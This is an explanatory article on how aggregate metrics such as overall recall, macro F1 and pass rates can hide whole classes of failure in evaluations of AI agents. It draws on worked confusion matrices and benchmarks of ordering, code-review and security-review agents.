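# How aggregate metrics hide failures in classification-based evaluation of AI agents

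## How an agent's behaviour becomes a score

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, usually by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. Developers test agents before release and after later changes, and many of these tests are a form of classification. An evaluator, which may be a few lines of code or a second language model, gives each run a label such as pass or fail, safe or unsafe, "wrong tool" or "lost context". An aggregate metric then reduces the labels to one number, for example the share of runs that passed. This number makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent, but it can stay high even when the evaluator misses every case of one kind of defect, or when the test set contains no such case.

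### From a run to a score

Most agent evaluations have four steps: software runs the agent on a test case, an evaluator labels the run, a rule decides whether the label counts as a failure, and a formula averages the results. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) documents all four for a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions about the products, applies dietary restrictions and places the order once the customer confirms it.

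The evaluation harness, or harness for short, is the software that runs the agent on test cases, collects the records and computes the scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for different software, which enables a model to act as an agent. For the ordering agent, the harness draws a scenario such as a large group order or a cancellation, a language, a customer who is either anonymous or known to the shop, and a length of five to nine customer turns. In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The harness stores the messages, tool calls and tool outputs of each run as a trace. The trace can differ from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by announcing that a flight is booked, but the database may not hold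 a reservation.

Next, an evaluator labels the run. Code can check an exact condition, such as the total price in the cart, quickly and consistently, but it tends to reject valid answers its author did not foresee. An LLM judge, a language model that usually scores against a written rubric, handles open-ended conversation better. Its verdicts vary between calls, and developers have to calibrate it against human reviewers, who are slower and cost more. The ordering agent's judge gives a pass or a fail on three axes (intent, brand voice and personalisation), with a reason for each and an optional note about a suspected bug. To assess the allergy run properly, an evaluator would have to check the allergy against the dairy items already in the cart. The rubric has no axis for safety, and the judge filed this scenario under brand voice.

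A label of this kind depends on what the detector measures. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that solves arithmetic problems using a calculator that sometimes returns wrong results. Suppose the calculator returns 29 where the right value is 30, and the agent carries on with 30 without calling the calculator again. A detector for the spread of errors correctly records that the agent did not reuse 29, while a detector for verification correctly records that it did not repeat the calculation. Someone who sees only the second label could easily conclude that the agent had trusted the faulty tool.

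The third step turns labels into reported failures. Anthropic describes three ways to combine scores from several evaluators on the same run: every evaluator must pass the run, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two. A customer-service agent that is polite and explains the refund clearly, but never issues it, fails under the first rule and may pass under the second. A gate is a rule that blocks a release or reports a failure when a measured result crosses a limit. The ordering agent's gate reports a failure only if the agent crashes, returns no response or violates a hard-coded check on a single turn. Zhang and colleagues checked the code and found that the gate does not use the judge's three axes, so a low score from the judge could not have made the allergy run a failure.

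The last step is to average the verdicts. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the gate's failure rate was 0%. Even a simple percentage depends on which runs are counted in the denominator, because some runs end without a usable verdict. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has fixed rules for these cases, which UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* illustrates with four samples. The first answer is correct and the second is incorrect. On the third sample the scoring code fails, and on the fourth the software cannot extract a grade from the judge's output. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two samples. If the third sample had instead failed while the agent was still working, and the user had set Inspect to score unfinished work, an incorrect partial answer would have counted and the accuracy would have been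 one in three.

When an agent attempts the same case several times, evaluators must also choose how to combine the results into a score. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed in all of three attempts about 42% of the time, as Anthropic calculates, and in at least one of the three about 98% of the time. The 42% figure matters most to a customer who expects the agent to work every time.

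Teams usually keep the results of an earlier version as a baseline and compare each new version's results with it. A regression is behaviour that worked in the earlier version but fails in the new one.

### Two settings for classification

In some evaluations, the agent itself is the classifier. For example, an agent that reviews code flags the passages it identifies as containing bugs. Testers who know where the bugs are can then count how many it found. The classes are kinds of bug, and the score measures the agent's ability to detect them.

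In other evaluations, the evaluator classifies the agent's runs as pass, fail or a kind of defect, as with the ordering agent. The reported failure rate then depends on both how often the agent fails and how often the evaluator catches a failure. If 20 of 100 runs are defective and the evaluator detects a quarter of them, the reported failure rate is 5%. A perfect evaluator would report the same rate for an agent that fails in 5 of 100 runs.

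Telling the two apart requires a set of runs whose true class someone has established independently, normally by reading the traces. Human labels also have limits. Adeniji and colleagues asked two annotators, who could not see the automatic labels, whether agents had really verified their results. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.29, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the human labels for whether the final answer was correct matched the automatic ones on every trace.

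### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix compares the assigned labels with the true classes. Each row is a true class, each column is an assigned class (some references swap the two), and each cell counts the cases with that combination. In the invented example below, an evaluator has labelled 100 runs of an ordering agent, and human reviewers have established the true class of each run.

| True class | Labelled "no defect" | Labelled "wrong tool" | Labelled "lost context" | Support |
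|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 79 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong tool | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Lost context | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The support of a class is the number of true cases in the test set, here the sum of its row. The other basic measures follow from treating each class as a yes-or-no question. For "wrong tool", the table contains 8 true positives (TP), which are wrong-tool runs with the right label. There are 4 false negatives (FN), wrong-tool runs that the evaluator passed as sound, and 2 false positives (FP), runs of another class that it labelled "wrong tool". The remaining 86 runs are true negatives. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library for machine learning, defines the measures as follows:

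- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of true cases that the evaluator detects, also known as sensitivity. For "wrong tool" it is 8/12, or 67%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flagged cases that truly belong to the class. Here it is 8/10, or 80%.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 16/22, or 73%.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. An evaluator with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, whereas the ordinary mean would be 55%.

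Accuracy, the share of all cases with the right label, is 87% in this example. The evaluator correctly labelled 79 sound runs and 8 wrong-tool runs, which lie on the table's diagonal, but it found none of the eight runs in which the agent lost context. How much a class like this affects an average of the per-class figures depends on the type of average. A micro average pools all cases, a macro average counts every class equally, and a weighted average weights each class by its support. When the agent is the classifier, the same table applies, with the agent's findings in the columns.

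A slice is a named subset of test cases that testers score separately. Testers normally decide which slice a case belongs to before the run, whereas an evaluator assigns a defect class afterwards. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, divide the tests for the same ordering agent into 23 slices according to the component under test. Of the 238 cases, 43 are in the slice on recognising the type of customer utterance, 16 are in the slice on escalation, and one is in the slice on language settings. Some harnesses group cases automatically. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes an Inspect function that computes a metric for each category of test case and prints it beside an overall figure.

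Rates from so few cases are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method whose ranges contain that rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Zhang and colleagues report that the ordering agent's gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, a recall of 22% with an interval from 6.3% to 54.7%. In another batch it caught 0 of 23 defects, with an interval from 0% to 14.3%.

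### Zero, undefined and not applicable

A class can be absent from the reported failures for different reasons. "Lost context" in the table above is a zero-recall class, meaning it has test cases but the evaluator detects none of them. Its recall of 0/8 is a real measurement, though from few cases. Its precision is undefined because the evaluator never used the label, so the formula divides zero by zero.

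An uncovered class has no test cases, so its recall is also zero divided by zero, and the test gives no information about how well the evaluator or the agent would do on it. By default, scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support* sets an undefined recall to 0 and raises a warning. An untested class then has the same recall in the table as one that the evaluator always misses, and only the support column shows the difference. The user can instead choose a "not a number" value, which the library leaves out of the averages. A class that occurs in neither the true labels nor the assigned ones does not appear in the table unless the user asks for it by name.

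Pass rates tend to err in the opposite direction, because a slice without cases has no failures and cannot lower an overall rate of 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore record the rate of an empty slice as null, never as 100%. Their stored baseline has an overall pass rate of 100% but lists four slices as uncovered: tool choice, memory, personalisation and recall of earlier reflections, none of which is a minor function for this kind of agent.

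The evaluator's question does not apply to some runs. If the calculator never returned a wrong value, the agent had no error to recover from, so neither "recovered" nor "did not recover" fits. In other runs, the question applies but the evaluator cannot answer it. Adeniji and colleagues traced the spread of errors with a detector that searches the steps after each wrong result for the wrong value and for the right one. In a pilot with the open model gpt-oss-20b, it found neither after 12 of 17 wrong results, so it could not determine whether those errors had spread. A revised detector, which also recognised values inside longer expressions and in the agent's prose, reduced the 12 undecided cases to 2 on the same traces. Most of the evidence was already in the traces, so a large number of undecided cases can also indicate a weak evaluator.

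How such cases are treated can change a rate considerably. Suppose the error had spread in one of the five cases that the first detector could decide. The rate of spread would be 20% of the decidable cases but only 6% of all 17, and readers who saw only the lower figure would not know that twelve unknowns had been counted as good behaviour. Runs cut off by a step limit before the agent has finished pose a similar problem.

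Inspect distinguishes some of these possibilities. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* advises developers to return no score when a run lies outside the evaluator's scope, as when a program that tests code is given an essay question. If the evaluator should have judged the run but did not, the developer should record an unscored result with a reason. Inspect's count of unscored samples includes only the second kind. Someone who sees the accuracy and that count, but not the size of the test set, cannot tell how many runs the evaluator skipped as out of scope.

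## How an average hides a class that is never detected

Overall recall is the average of the recalls of the individual classes, weighted by the number of cases in each. A class that is never detected can therefore lower overall recall by no more than its share of the cases. The same weighting sets exact limits on what a reader can infer about any one class from overall recall.

### Share times recall

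Suppose a test set contains N defects, n of them belong to one class, and an evaluator detects d of those n. The class then adds d/N to the overall recall, which is the product of two simpler fractions:

d/N = (n/N) × (d/n)

The first fraction is the class's share of all defects, and the second is its recall. Adding up the classes gives the identity:

Overall recall = sum over classes of (share × recall)

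A class with zero recall adds nothing to this sum. If the evaluator had detected every case, the class would have added its full share, so missing them all lowers the sum by at most that share.

The table below applies the identity to an invented test set of 1,000 defects. The last two columns show a later version of the same evaluator.

| Class | Defects | Caught by version 1 | Recall | Caught by version 2 | Recall |
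|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 480 | 96% | 500 | 100% |
| B | 300 | 282 | 94% | 300 | 100% |
| C | 120 | 108 | 90% | 110 | 91.7% |
| D | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| E | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Overall | 1,000 | 910 | 91.0% | 910 | 91.0% |
| Macro recall | | | 72.0% | | 58.3% |

Version 1 catches 910 of the 1,000 defects but none in class E. Because class E makes up only 3% of the defects, detecting all of them would raise overall recall only to 94.0%. Macro recall, the unweighted mean of the five class recalls, is 72.0%.

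The overall recall does set a minimum recall for each of the large classes. Version 1 misses 90 defects in total, and even if all 90 belonged to class A, its recall would still be 82%. Likewise, class B could not fall below 70% or class C below 25%. In general, the recall of a class is at least 1 − (1 − overall recall) / share, where share is the class's share of all defects. For any class with 90 cases or fewer, this minimum is zero or negative, so an overall recall of 91.0% is compatible with complete failure on class D, class E or both.

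### Losses that cancel out

Version 2 no longer catches anything in class D, where version 1 caught 40 of 50 defects. It also catches 20 more defects in class A, 18 more in class B and 2 more in class C, so the total is still 910. As long as both versions run on the same test set, the shares are fixed and the identity holds for changes too:

Change in overall recall = sum over classes of (share × change in recall)

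The three gains add up to 4.0 percentage points (0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.12 × 1.67), and the loss is also 4.0 points (0.05 × 80).

Macro recall drops by almost 14 points, so a team that tracked it would notice. But a macro average can also hide the loss of a class when gains in other classes offset it. If version 2 had caught every defect in classes A, B and C, none in class D and 18 of the 30 in class E, macro recall would have stayed at 72.0% and overall recall would have risen to 93.8%.

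The same identity applies to pass rates, with slices in place of classes. If the ordering agent started with a 100% pass rate on its suite of 238 cases, failing all 16 escalation cases would lower the overall rate by 6.7 points, while failing the single language-settings case would lower it by 0.4 points.

If the mix of classes in the test set changes between versions, overall recall can change even when recall on each class stays the same. Suppose testers add 500 defects of class A, and version 1 catches 96% of them, as before. Its overall recall rises from 91.0% to 92.7%, although it is no better at detecting any kind of defect.

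### Accuracy when most runs are sound

Recall leaves out the sound runs, but accuracy includes them, and they are usually by far the largest class. If 100 of 10,000 runs are defective and an evaluator passes every run, its accuracy is 99%. A second evaluator that finds 80 of the 100 defects and raises 200 false alarms makes 220 errors, so its accuracy is only 97.8%. The second evaluator is still better if a missed defect does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

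*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse sound recordings, gives a similar example. In a set of 90 clean and 10 corrupted recordings, an agent that calls every recording clean has an accuracy of 0.90. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, the mean of the recalls on the two classes, which is 0.5 for any agent that always gives the same answer. *RePolicy* (2026), which evaluates safeguards for agents, reports F1 for the unsafe class alone. This F1 does not count safe runs that were correctly passed, so an evaluator that flags no unsafe runs scores zero.

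The choice of metric can also change which of two working judges scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 violated a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), F1 and macro F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

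Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because they want to use judges to compare models. If a share x of a model's responses are violations, a judge reports a rate of

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is its recall on violations, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses it flags. When the judge assesses two models, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. This factor is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.1 or 4.9 points. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as this factor.

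In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge by balanced accuracy picked the best of three candidates 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But Collot and colleagues drew both rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than chance, and the margins might differ among judges that a team would seriously consider. A team whose staff must review every flag could reasonably choose judge B, since about two thirds of judge A's flags are false.

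If all defects are grouped into a single class, none of these metrics shows that the judge misses one kind of defect. Version 1 in the table above has a recall of 91.0% on "defective" runs, and balanced accuracy would use that figure without showing that version 1 never detects class E. The formula for comparing models also assumes that the judge has the same recall for both models. If all of one agent's defects belonged to class E, version 1 would detect none of them, and the agent's measured defect rate would consist only of false alarms.

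### Micro, macro and weighted F1

With several classes, precision and recall both matter, so teams often report an average F1. The three types of average give these formulas:

- Micro F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), where Σ adds up the counts of all classes.
- Macro F1 = ΣF1 / k, where k is the number of classes.
- Weighted F1 = Σ(share × F1), where the share of a class is its support divided by the number of cases.

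In the previous section's confusion matrix, which covers 100 runs of an ordering agent, F1 is 93% for "no defect", 73% for "wrong tool" and zero for "lost context". The averages range from 55% for macro F1 to 83% for weighted F1 and 87% for micro F1.

Micro F1 equals accuracy here, as it always does when each case has exactly one true class and one assigned class and the average covers all classes. Each error is then a false negative for one class and a false positive for another, so the total of each equals the number of errors. But if the average covers only the two defect classes, there are 8 true positives, 2 false positives and 12 false negatives, and micro F1 drops to 53%. Unless a report specifies whether its micro F1 includes the "no defect" class, readers can't tell which of these two figures it is.

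Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes an additional error, and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. Macro recall has a clearer meaning. It is the probability of a correct label if one picks a class at random and then picks a case at random from that class. It is also the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were equally common.

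Macro averages give small classes more influence, but each class counts for less as the number of classes grows. With 20 defect classes, a class with an F1 of zero by itself lowers macro F1 by at most 0.05. Macro F1 can therefore still reach 0.95 if the evaluator scores perfectly on the other 19 classes and labels the missed cases "no defect", provided that label is left out of the average. If the evaluator assigns the missed cases to other defect classes instead, those classes lose some precision and macro F1 is slightly lower. A macro average over 20 classes rules out a class at zero only if it is above 0.95. For the five classes in the table above, it must be above 0.80.

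A contest to classify the sentiment of tweets shows a milder form of the problem. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall over three classes. According to Opitz, one of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%, with a mean of 68.1%. The fifth-place system had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, with a mean of 66.9%, and the highest accuracy of the top eight. The winner ranked higher because its high recall in one class outweighed missing almost half of another.

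The geometric mean does not allow this kind of compensation. It is the k-th root of the product of k recalls, so it is zero whenever any recall is zero. It is zero for both versions in the table above, which correctly shows that each misses a class but not that version 2 misses one more than version 1. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that generate long videos, considers this trade-off for a score of 0.8 and an honesty score of 0. Their geometric mean would be zero. The benchmark instead uses the ordinary mean, 0.4, which still reflects the first score, and keeps both scores beside it.

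An evaluation can also cap the average. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks agent traces with several evaluators and weights them 3 (critical), 2 (important) or 1 (minor). A trace's score is the weighted average, but it cannot exceed the lowest score from a critical evaluator. For example, an evaluation might have two critical evaluators, two important ones and one minor one. If one critical evaluator gives a zero and the rest give full marks, the weighted average is 8/11, or 73%, but the cap reduces the score to zero. The cap does not apply to the other tiers, so if the only zero came from an important evaluator, the score would be 82%.

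### Two formulas called macro F1

The name "macro F1" refers to two different calculations. One computes F1 for each class and averages the results, as in the formula above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) calls the first "averaged F1" and the second "F1 of averages". It proves that the second is never lower than the first and that the gap can approach 0.5.

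The gap between averaged F1 and the F1 of averages is widest when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. In one example from Opitz and Burst, class a has 100 cases, and the classifier labels them all correctly. Class b has 10,100 cases, of which the classifier labels 100 correctly and assigns the other 10,000 to class a. It is therefore right in about 2% of all cases. Class a has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 1%, while class b has a precision of 100% and a recall of about 1%. F1 is about 2% for each class, so averaged F1 is also about 2%. The F1 of averages is 50.5%, because it is computed from mean precision and mean recall, which are both 50.5%.

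Most differences are far smaller. The two formulas give 55.2% and 55.5% for the ordering agent's confusion matrix, because precision and recall are similar within each class. But the choice of formula can still affect comparisons. In a pair of small examples, a shift towards one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55, while averaged F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 because people usually choose a macro average to give rare classes equal weight, and the F1 of averages can be high for a heavily biased classifier.

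Readers often cannot tell which formula a paper used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from classification contests in SemEval, an annual series on language processing, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. In one contest, a team discovered too late that the organisers calculated macro F1 from averaged precision and averaged recall.

Agent benchmarks can have the same problem. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well research agents find and organise the papers that an expert survey would cite. Its F1 combines a micro-averaged recall, which pools the papers of all surveys, with a macro-averaged precision, which gives each survey equal weight. An appendix identifies the recall formula by comparing six candidates with the published column. The choice of average has little effect here. The best agent's recall is 20.9% under the micro average and 22.1% under the macro average,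 and the agents rank in the same order under both.

### Groups without a label

All of these averages are calculated from the counts for each labelled class. If an evaluator fails on a group of cases that has no label of its own, the class counts hide that failure before any averaging over classes. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a class contains unrecognised subsets and performance on some of them is much worse than on the class as a whole.

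Their best-known example is a model that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.87 overall. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. After he labelled the drains, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, who made up 80% of the positive cases, and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain were already being treated, so the model was weakest on the patients for whom a missed diagnosis was most dangerous.

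A model can fail on a group that is not rare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". They found an AUC of 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labels had often missed it. In a third dataset, a model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Because the subtle group is so small, missing 10% of it lowers overall sensitivity by only about 0.6 points.

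A labelled class can conceal such a group because, by the share-times-recall identity, the recall of the class is a weighted average of the recalls of its subgroups. In the table above, version 1 catches 480 of the 500 defects in class A. The 20 misses may be scattered at random, or they may be every case of one kind. If class A were "lost context", for example, they could be all the runs in which an ordering agent forgot an allergy. The recall of class A would be 96% either way, so every metric computed from the class recalls would also be the same, including the geometric mean and the minimum over classes.

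Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, formalise the problem by giving each case an unobserved subclass that determines its labelled class. Ordinary accuracy averages over all cases, whereas their "robust accuracy" is the lowest accuracy on any subclass. They distinguish two causes of a gap between these measures. Some subclasses resemble another class so closely that no classifier can do well on them. Others are merely rare, and training for average accuracy neglects them. In a constructed example, as the share of the rare subclasses approaches zero, a standard classifier's accuracy on the worst one also approaches zero, even though a different classifier could label almost all of that subclass's cases correctly. The two classifiers would have nearly the same overall accuracy, because the rare subclasses make up so few of the cases.

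These measurements come from image classifiers, so they give little evidence of how large the gaps are for language-model agents. But the arithmetic is the same for any kind of classifier. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) apply the concept to rare facts, languages and dialects in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and observe that public leaderboards seldom report results for such groups separately. Finding unlabelled groups requires extra labels, a review of errors or automatic clustering, all described in the section on reporting results by class.

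### When the average is the right number

A developer who has to choose between two versions of a system needs some way to set gains in one class against losses in another. Statistical decision theory offers a principled one, the expected cost. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, defines it as the average cost of the classifier's decisions, where each combination of true class and decision has its own cost. If only missed defects have a cost, the formula becomes:

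Expected cost = sum over classes of (share × cost of a miss × (1 − recall))

An average recall that weights each class by its share times its cost equals 1 minus the ratio of the expected cost to the cost of missing everything. If the shares match those the system will meet in use and the costs are right, this average ranks versions exactly by their expected losses.

By this standard, the overall recall of 91.0% can be adequate. Both versions in the table above miss 90 defects. If every missed defect costs the same and the test set matches actual use, their losses are equal. The fall in macro recall is then a false alarm, and the collapse in class D recall is no reason to prefer version 1. But if a miss in class E costs 50 times as much as any other, version 1's cost-weighted recall is only 36.8%, and class E accounts for 96% of the expected cost.

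Every average gives each error a weight, whether or not anyone chose it. Accuracy treats all errors as equally serious. Balanced accuracy, as Ferrer shows, weights an error in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class. Macro recall therefore counts a miss in class E as almost 17 times as serious as one in class A, because class A has almost 17 times as many cases in the test set. These weights may reflect the actual seriousness of the errors better than equal weights would, but only by coincidence.

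Treating an average as an expected loss is most plausible for a routine task with stable use, where the test cases are a random sample of real cases and each failure costs about the same, such as one refund. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that accuracy is meaningful only if different errors are equally serious, class frequencies are stable and the people concerned agree on the trade-offs. In criminal sentencing, for example, accuracy would give wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release the same weight.

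Test sets rarely contain each kind of case in the right proportion, partly because of how developers build them. Collot and colleagues point out that the true labels are unknown when developers collect the cases, and that rare behaviours such as safety violations are expensive to find. Developers may also deliberately add rare cases to measure them better, which is sensible but changes the weights. Badhe and colleagues note that many benchmarks for language models take their questions from standardised exams or Wikipedia trivia, so local history and specialised technical knowledge hardly appear. The single language-settings case in the ordering agent's suite would have the right weight only if such settings accounted for about 0.4% of the expected harm.

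Wrong class shares in a test set also affect F1 through precision, which depends on how common positive cases are. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) describe a classifier that detects 68% of positive cases and wrongly flags 4% of negative ones. When half of all cases are positive, its precision is 94.4% and its F1 is 79.1%, but these fall to 47.2% and 55.7% when 5% are positive.

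Developers can correct the class shares without collecting a new test set. Ferrer recommends measuring the rates within each class on the existing data and then weighting them by the class frequencies expected in use. If classes A to E made up 33%, 30%, 12%, 5% and 20% of the defects in use, the overall recall of version 1 would be 74.7%. For biomedical image analysis, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) likewise recommends expected cost over balanced accuracy when the metric should explicitly include the expected frequencies.

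This correction assumes that recall within a class is the same in use as in the test. If the evaluator always misses a hidden subgroup of the class, and that subgroup is more common among real users than among the test cases, the true recall of the class is lower than the measured recall.

The formula also needs a recall for every class, and a class without test cases has none. Leaving that class out affects the overall score. In one case in *VAHBench*, a system scores 64.00 when its result for consistency is missing and 25.40 when the result is a measured zero. A range is more accurate than a single figure here. Suppose an evaluator has a recall of 91.0% on the classes with test cases, and an untested class will make up 5% of the defects in use. The evaluator's overall recall then lies between 86.5% and 91.5%.

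## Agents and scanners that miss whole classes

The invented evaluator in the previous section never detected class E. Studies published in 2026 report similar results for agents that review code, classifiers that check an agent's tool calls, and scanners that look for malicious add-ons. A recall of zero can mean either that the system is unable to recognise the defect or that the testers did not give it the evidence it needed.

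### A zero on memory bugs

Code-review agents read a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, and comment on possible bugs. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on real bugs from large open-source projects such as Django. For each bug, the researchers traced the lines that the fix removed back to the pull request that added them. The agent reviews that pull request without knowing about the bug. An LLM judge then compares each of the agent's comments with a description of the bug.

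Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini on 174 cases, running each model in two kinds of agent. The single-shot agent reviews a code change once, while the Reflexion agent reviews it again for bugs it missed. Overall recall ranged from 18.4% (32 bugs) for the single-shot agent with GPT-5-mini to 32.8% (57 bugs) for the Reflexion agent with GPT-5.2. None of the four configurations found any memory bugs, a category that includes memory leaks and access beyond the allocated memory.

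This zero comes from few cases. Structural bugs, which are errors in a program's logic or control flow, make up 139 of the 174 cases, and the other 35 are split between memory bugs and all other categories. If there were five memory bugs, an agent that finds 30% of bugs of every kind would still miss all five about 17% of the time. The section on reporting results by class explains how to calculate this uncertainty. The four zeros are also not independent, because every configuration reviewed the same cases.

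Other classes have no cases. None of the 174 bugs has security or maintainability as its main impact, so recall for those classes is undefined. Pereira and colleagues also discarded bugs whose faulty lines came from more than one pull request, so the benchmark does not cover defects that arise from a combination of changes.

### Do memory bugs show only at run time?

Pereira and colleagues consider the zero plausible because developers generally identify memory problems from traces of a running program. Their agents received only the changed lines and the pull request's description. If the explanation is right, the agents scored zero because of the evidence they were given, and a better model would have scored zero too.

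The selection process counts against this explanation, because a bug entered the benchmark only if a language model classified it as one that a more careful review might have prevented. But that model saw the bug report and the fix, and a bug that is obvious next to its fix can be hard to spot without it. The agents' instructions do not explain the zero well either, since the Reflexion agent's prompts included an instruction to look for memory leaks.

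A later paper, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), provides a better test. Its benchmark contains 265 security flaws from nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. In almost every case, the agent reviews the historical change that introduced the flaw. The agent can also search the rest of the project's code. An LLM judge credits a finding only if it explains the cause of the flaw.

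Of the 265 flaws, 125 concern memory safety. Yang and colleagues ran one of the systems, OpenAI's Codex Security, as a static scan, which analyses code without running it. It found 76 of the 125 (60.8%), so many memory flaws are visible in the source code. Running a program can also reveal less than reading its code. In one Firefox flaw, parts of the program could access the same data at the same time without proper coordination. Running the affected code under a memory checker produced no error, but comparing the source with the later fix revealed the problem.

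The claim that memory bugs show only at run time is too strong. The CR-Bench agents may still have lacked evidence, because they could not look at the code around the change. For example, in a flaw in Wasmtime, one of the nine projects, the changed code is written for one kind of table index, but unchanged code elsewhere still supplies another. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines cannot confirm the mismatch.

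The two benchmarks also differ in their models and programming languages. Python manages memory automatically, so memory bugs in Django are likely to differ in kind from those in OpenSSL. A direct test would give the same agents the same memory bugs under three conditions: with only the changed lines, with the whole project, and with a trace of the failing program. If recall rose only with the trace, Pereira and colleagues' explanation would be right for these bugs.

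### When other agents find the same flaws

Every agent in the security benchmark gets the same evidence, which makes zero recall on a class easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested eight models in general-purpose coding tools. Overall recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. The table below shows recall by class for two of the eight agents, the mean of all eight, and Codex Security, which is not included in the mean.

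| Class of flaw | Support | MiniMax M3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Mean of eight agents | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 125 | 40.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% | 60.8% |
| Logic error | 86 | 18.6% | 61.6% | 51.5% | 33.7% |
| Integer overflow | 44 | 45.5% | 68.2% | 62.8% | 43.2% |
| Concurrency | 10 | 0% | 60.0% | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Overall | 265 | 32.5% | 74.0% | 63.3% | 47.5% |

MiniMax M3 found none of the ten concurrency flaws, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. The other seven agents each found three to six, so the evidence was sufficient for at least some of these flaws, and the zero reflects the model or how it worked with its tools. Chance may have contributed, since each agent had only one attempt per flaw. But if MiniMax M3's recall on concurrency flaws matched its overall recall of 32.5%, it would miss all ten only about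 2% of the time.

MiniMax M3's zero recall on concurrency flaws has little effect on its overall recall, which would have risen from 32.5% to 36.2% if it had found all ten. It missed seven times as many logic errors (70), but its recall on them is low rather than zero, so a team that looked only for zeros would overlook that class.

Changing the model can reduce a weakness in a class even when the evidence stays the same. With the same tools and reasoning setting, GPT-6 sol had higher recall than GPT-5.6 sol on logic errors (67.4% versus 43.0%) and integer overflows (79.5% versus 45.5%). The older model's misses in these two classes were therefore partly due to the model itself.

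The search procedure also affects how many flaws an agent finds. Claude Opus 5.5 found six of the ten concurrency flaws in an ordinary review and all ten in Anthropic's Defending Code harness, which is software for security reviews. It reported 8.4 findings per change in the harness, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary review, and the median cost was about ten times as high. Someone has to read the extra findings, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many were correct because their reference answers do not list every flaw in a change.

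### Flaws that no agent found

All eight agents missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws, and Codex Security missed them too. If the agents' misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be less than one. Of the 23 flaws, 13 are logic errors.

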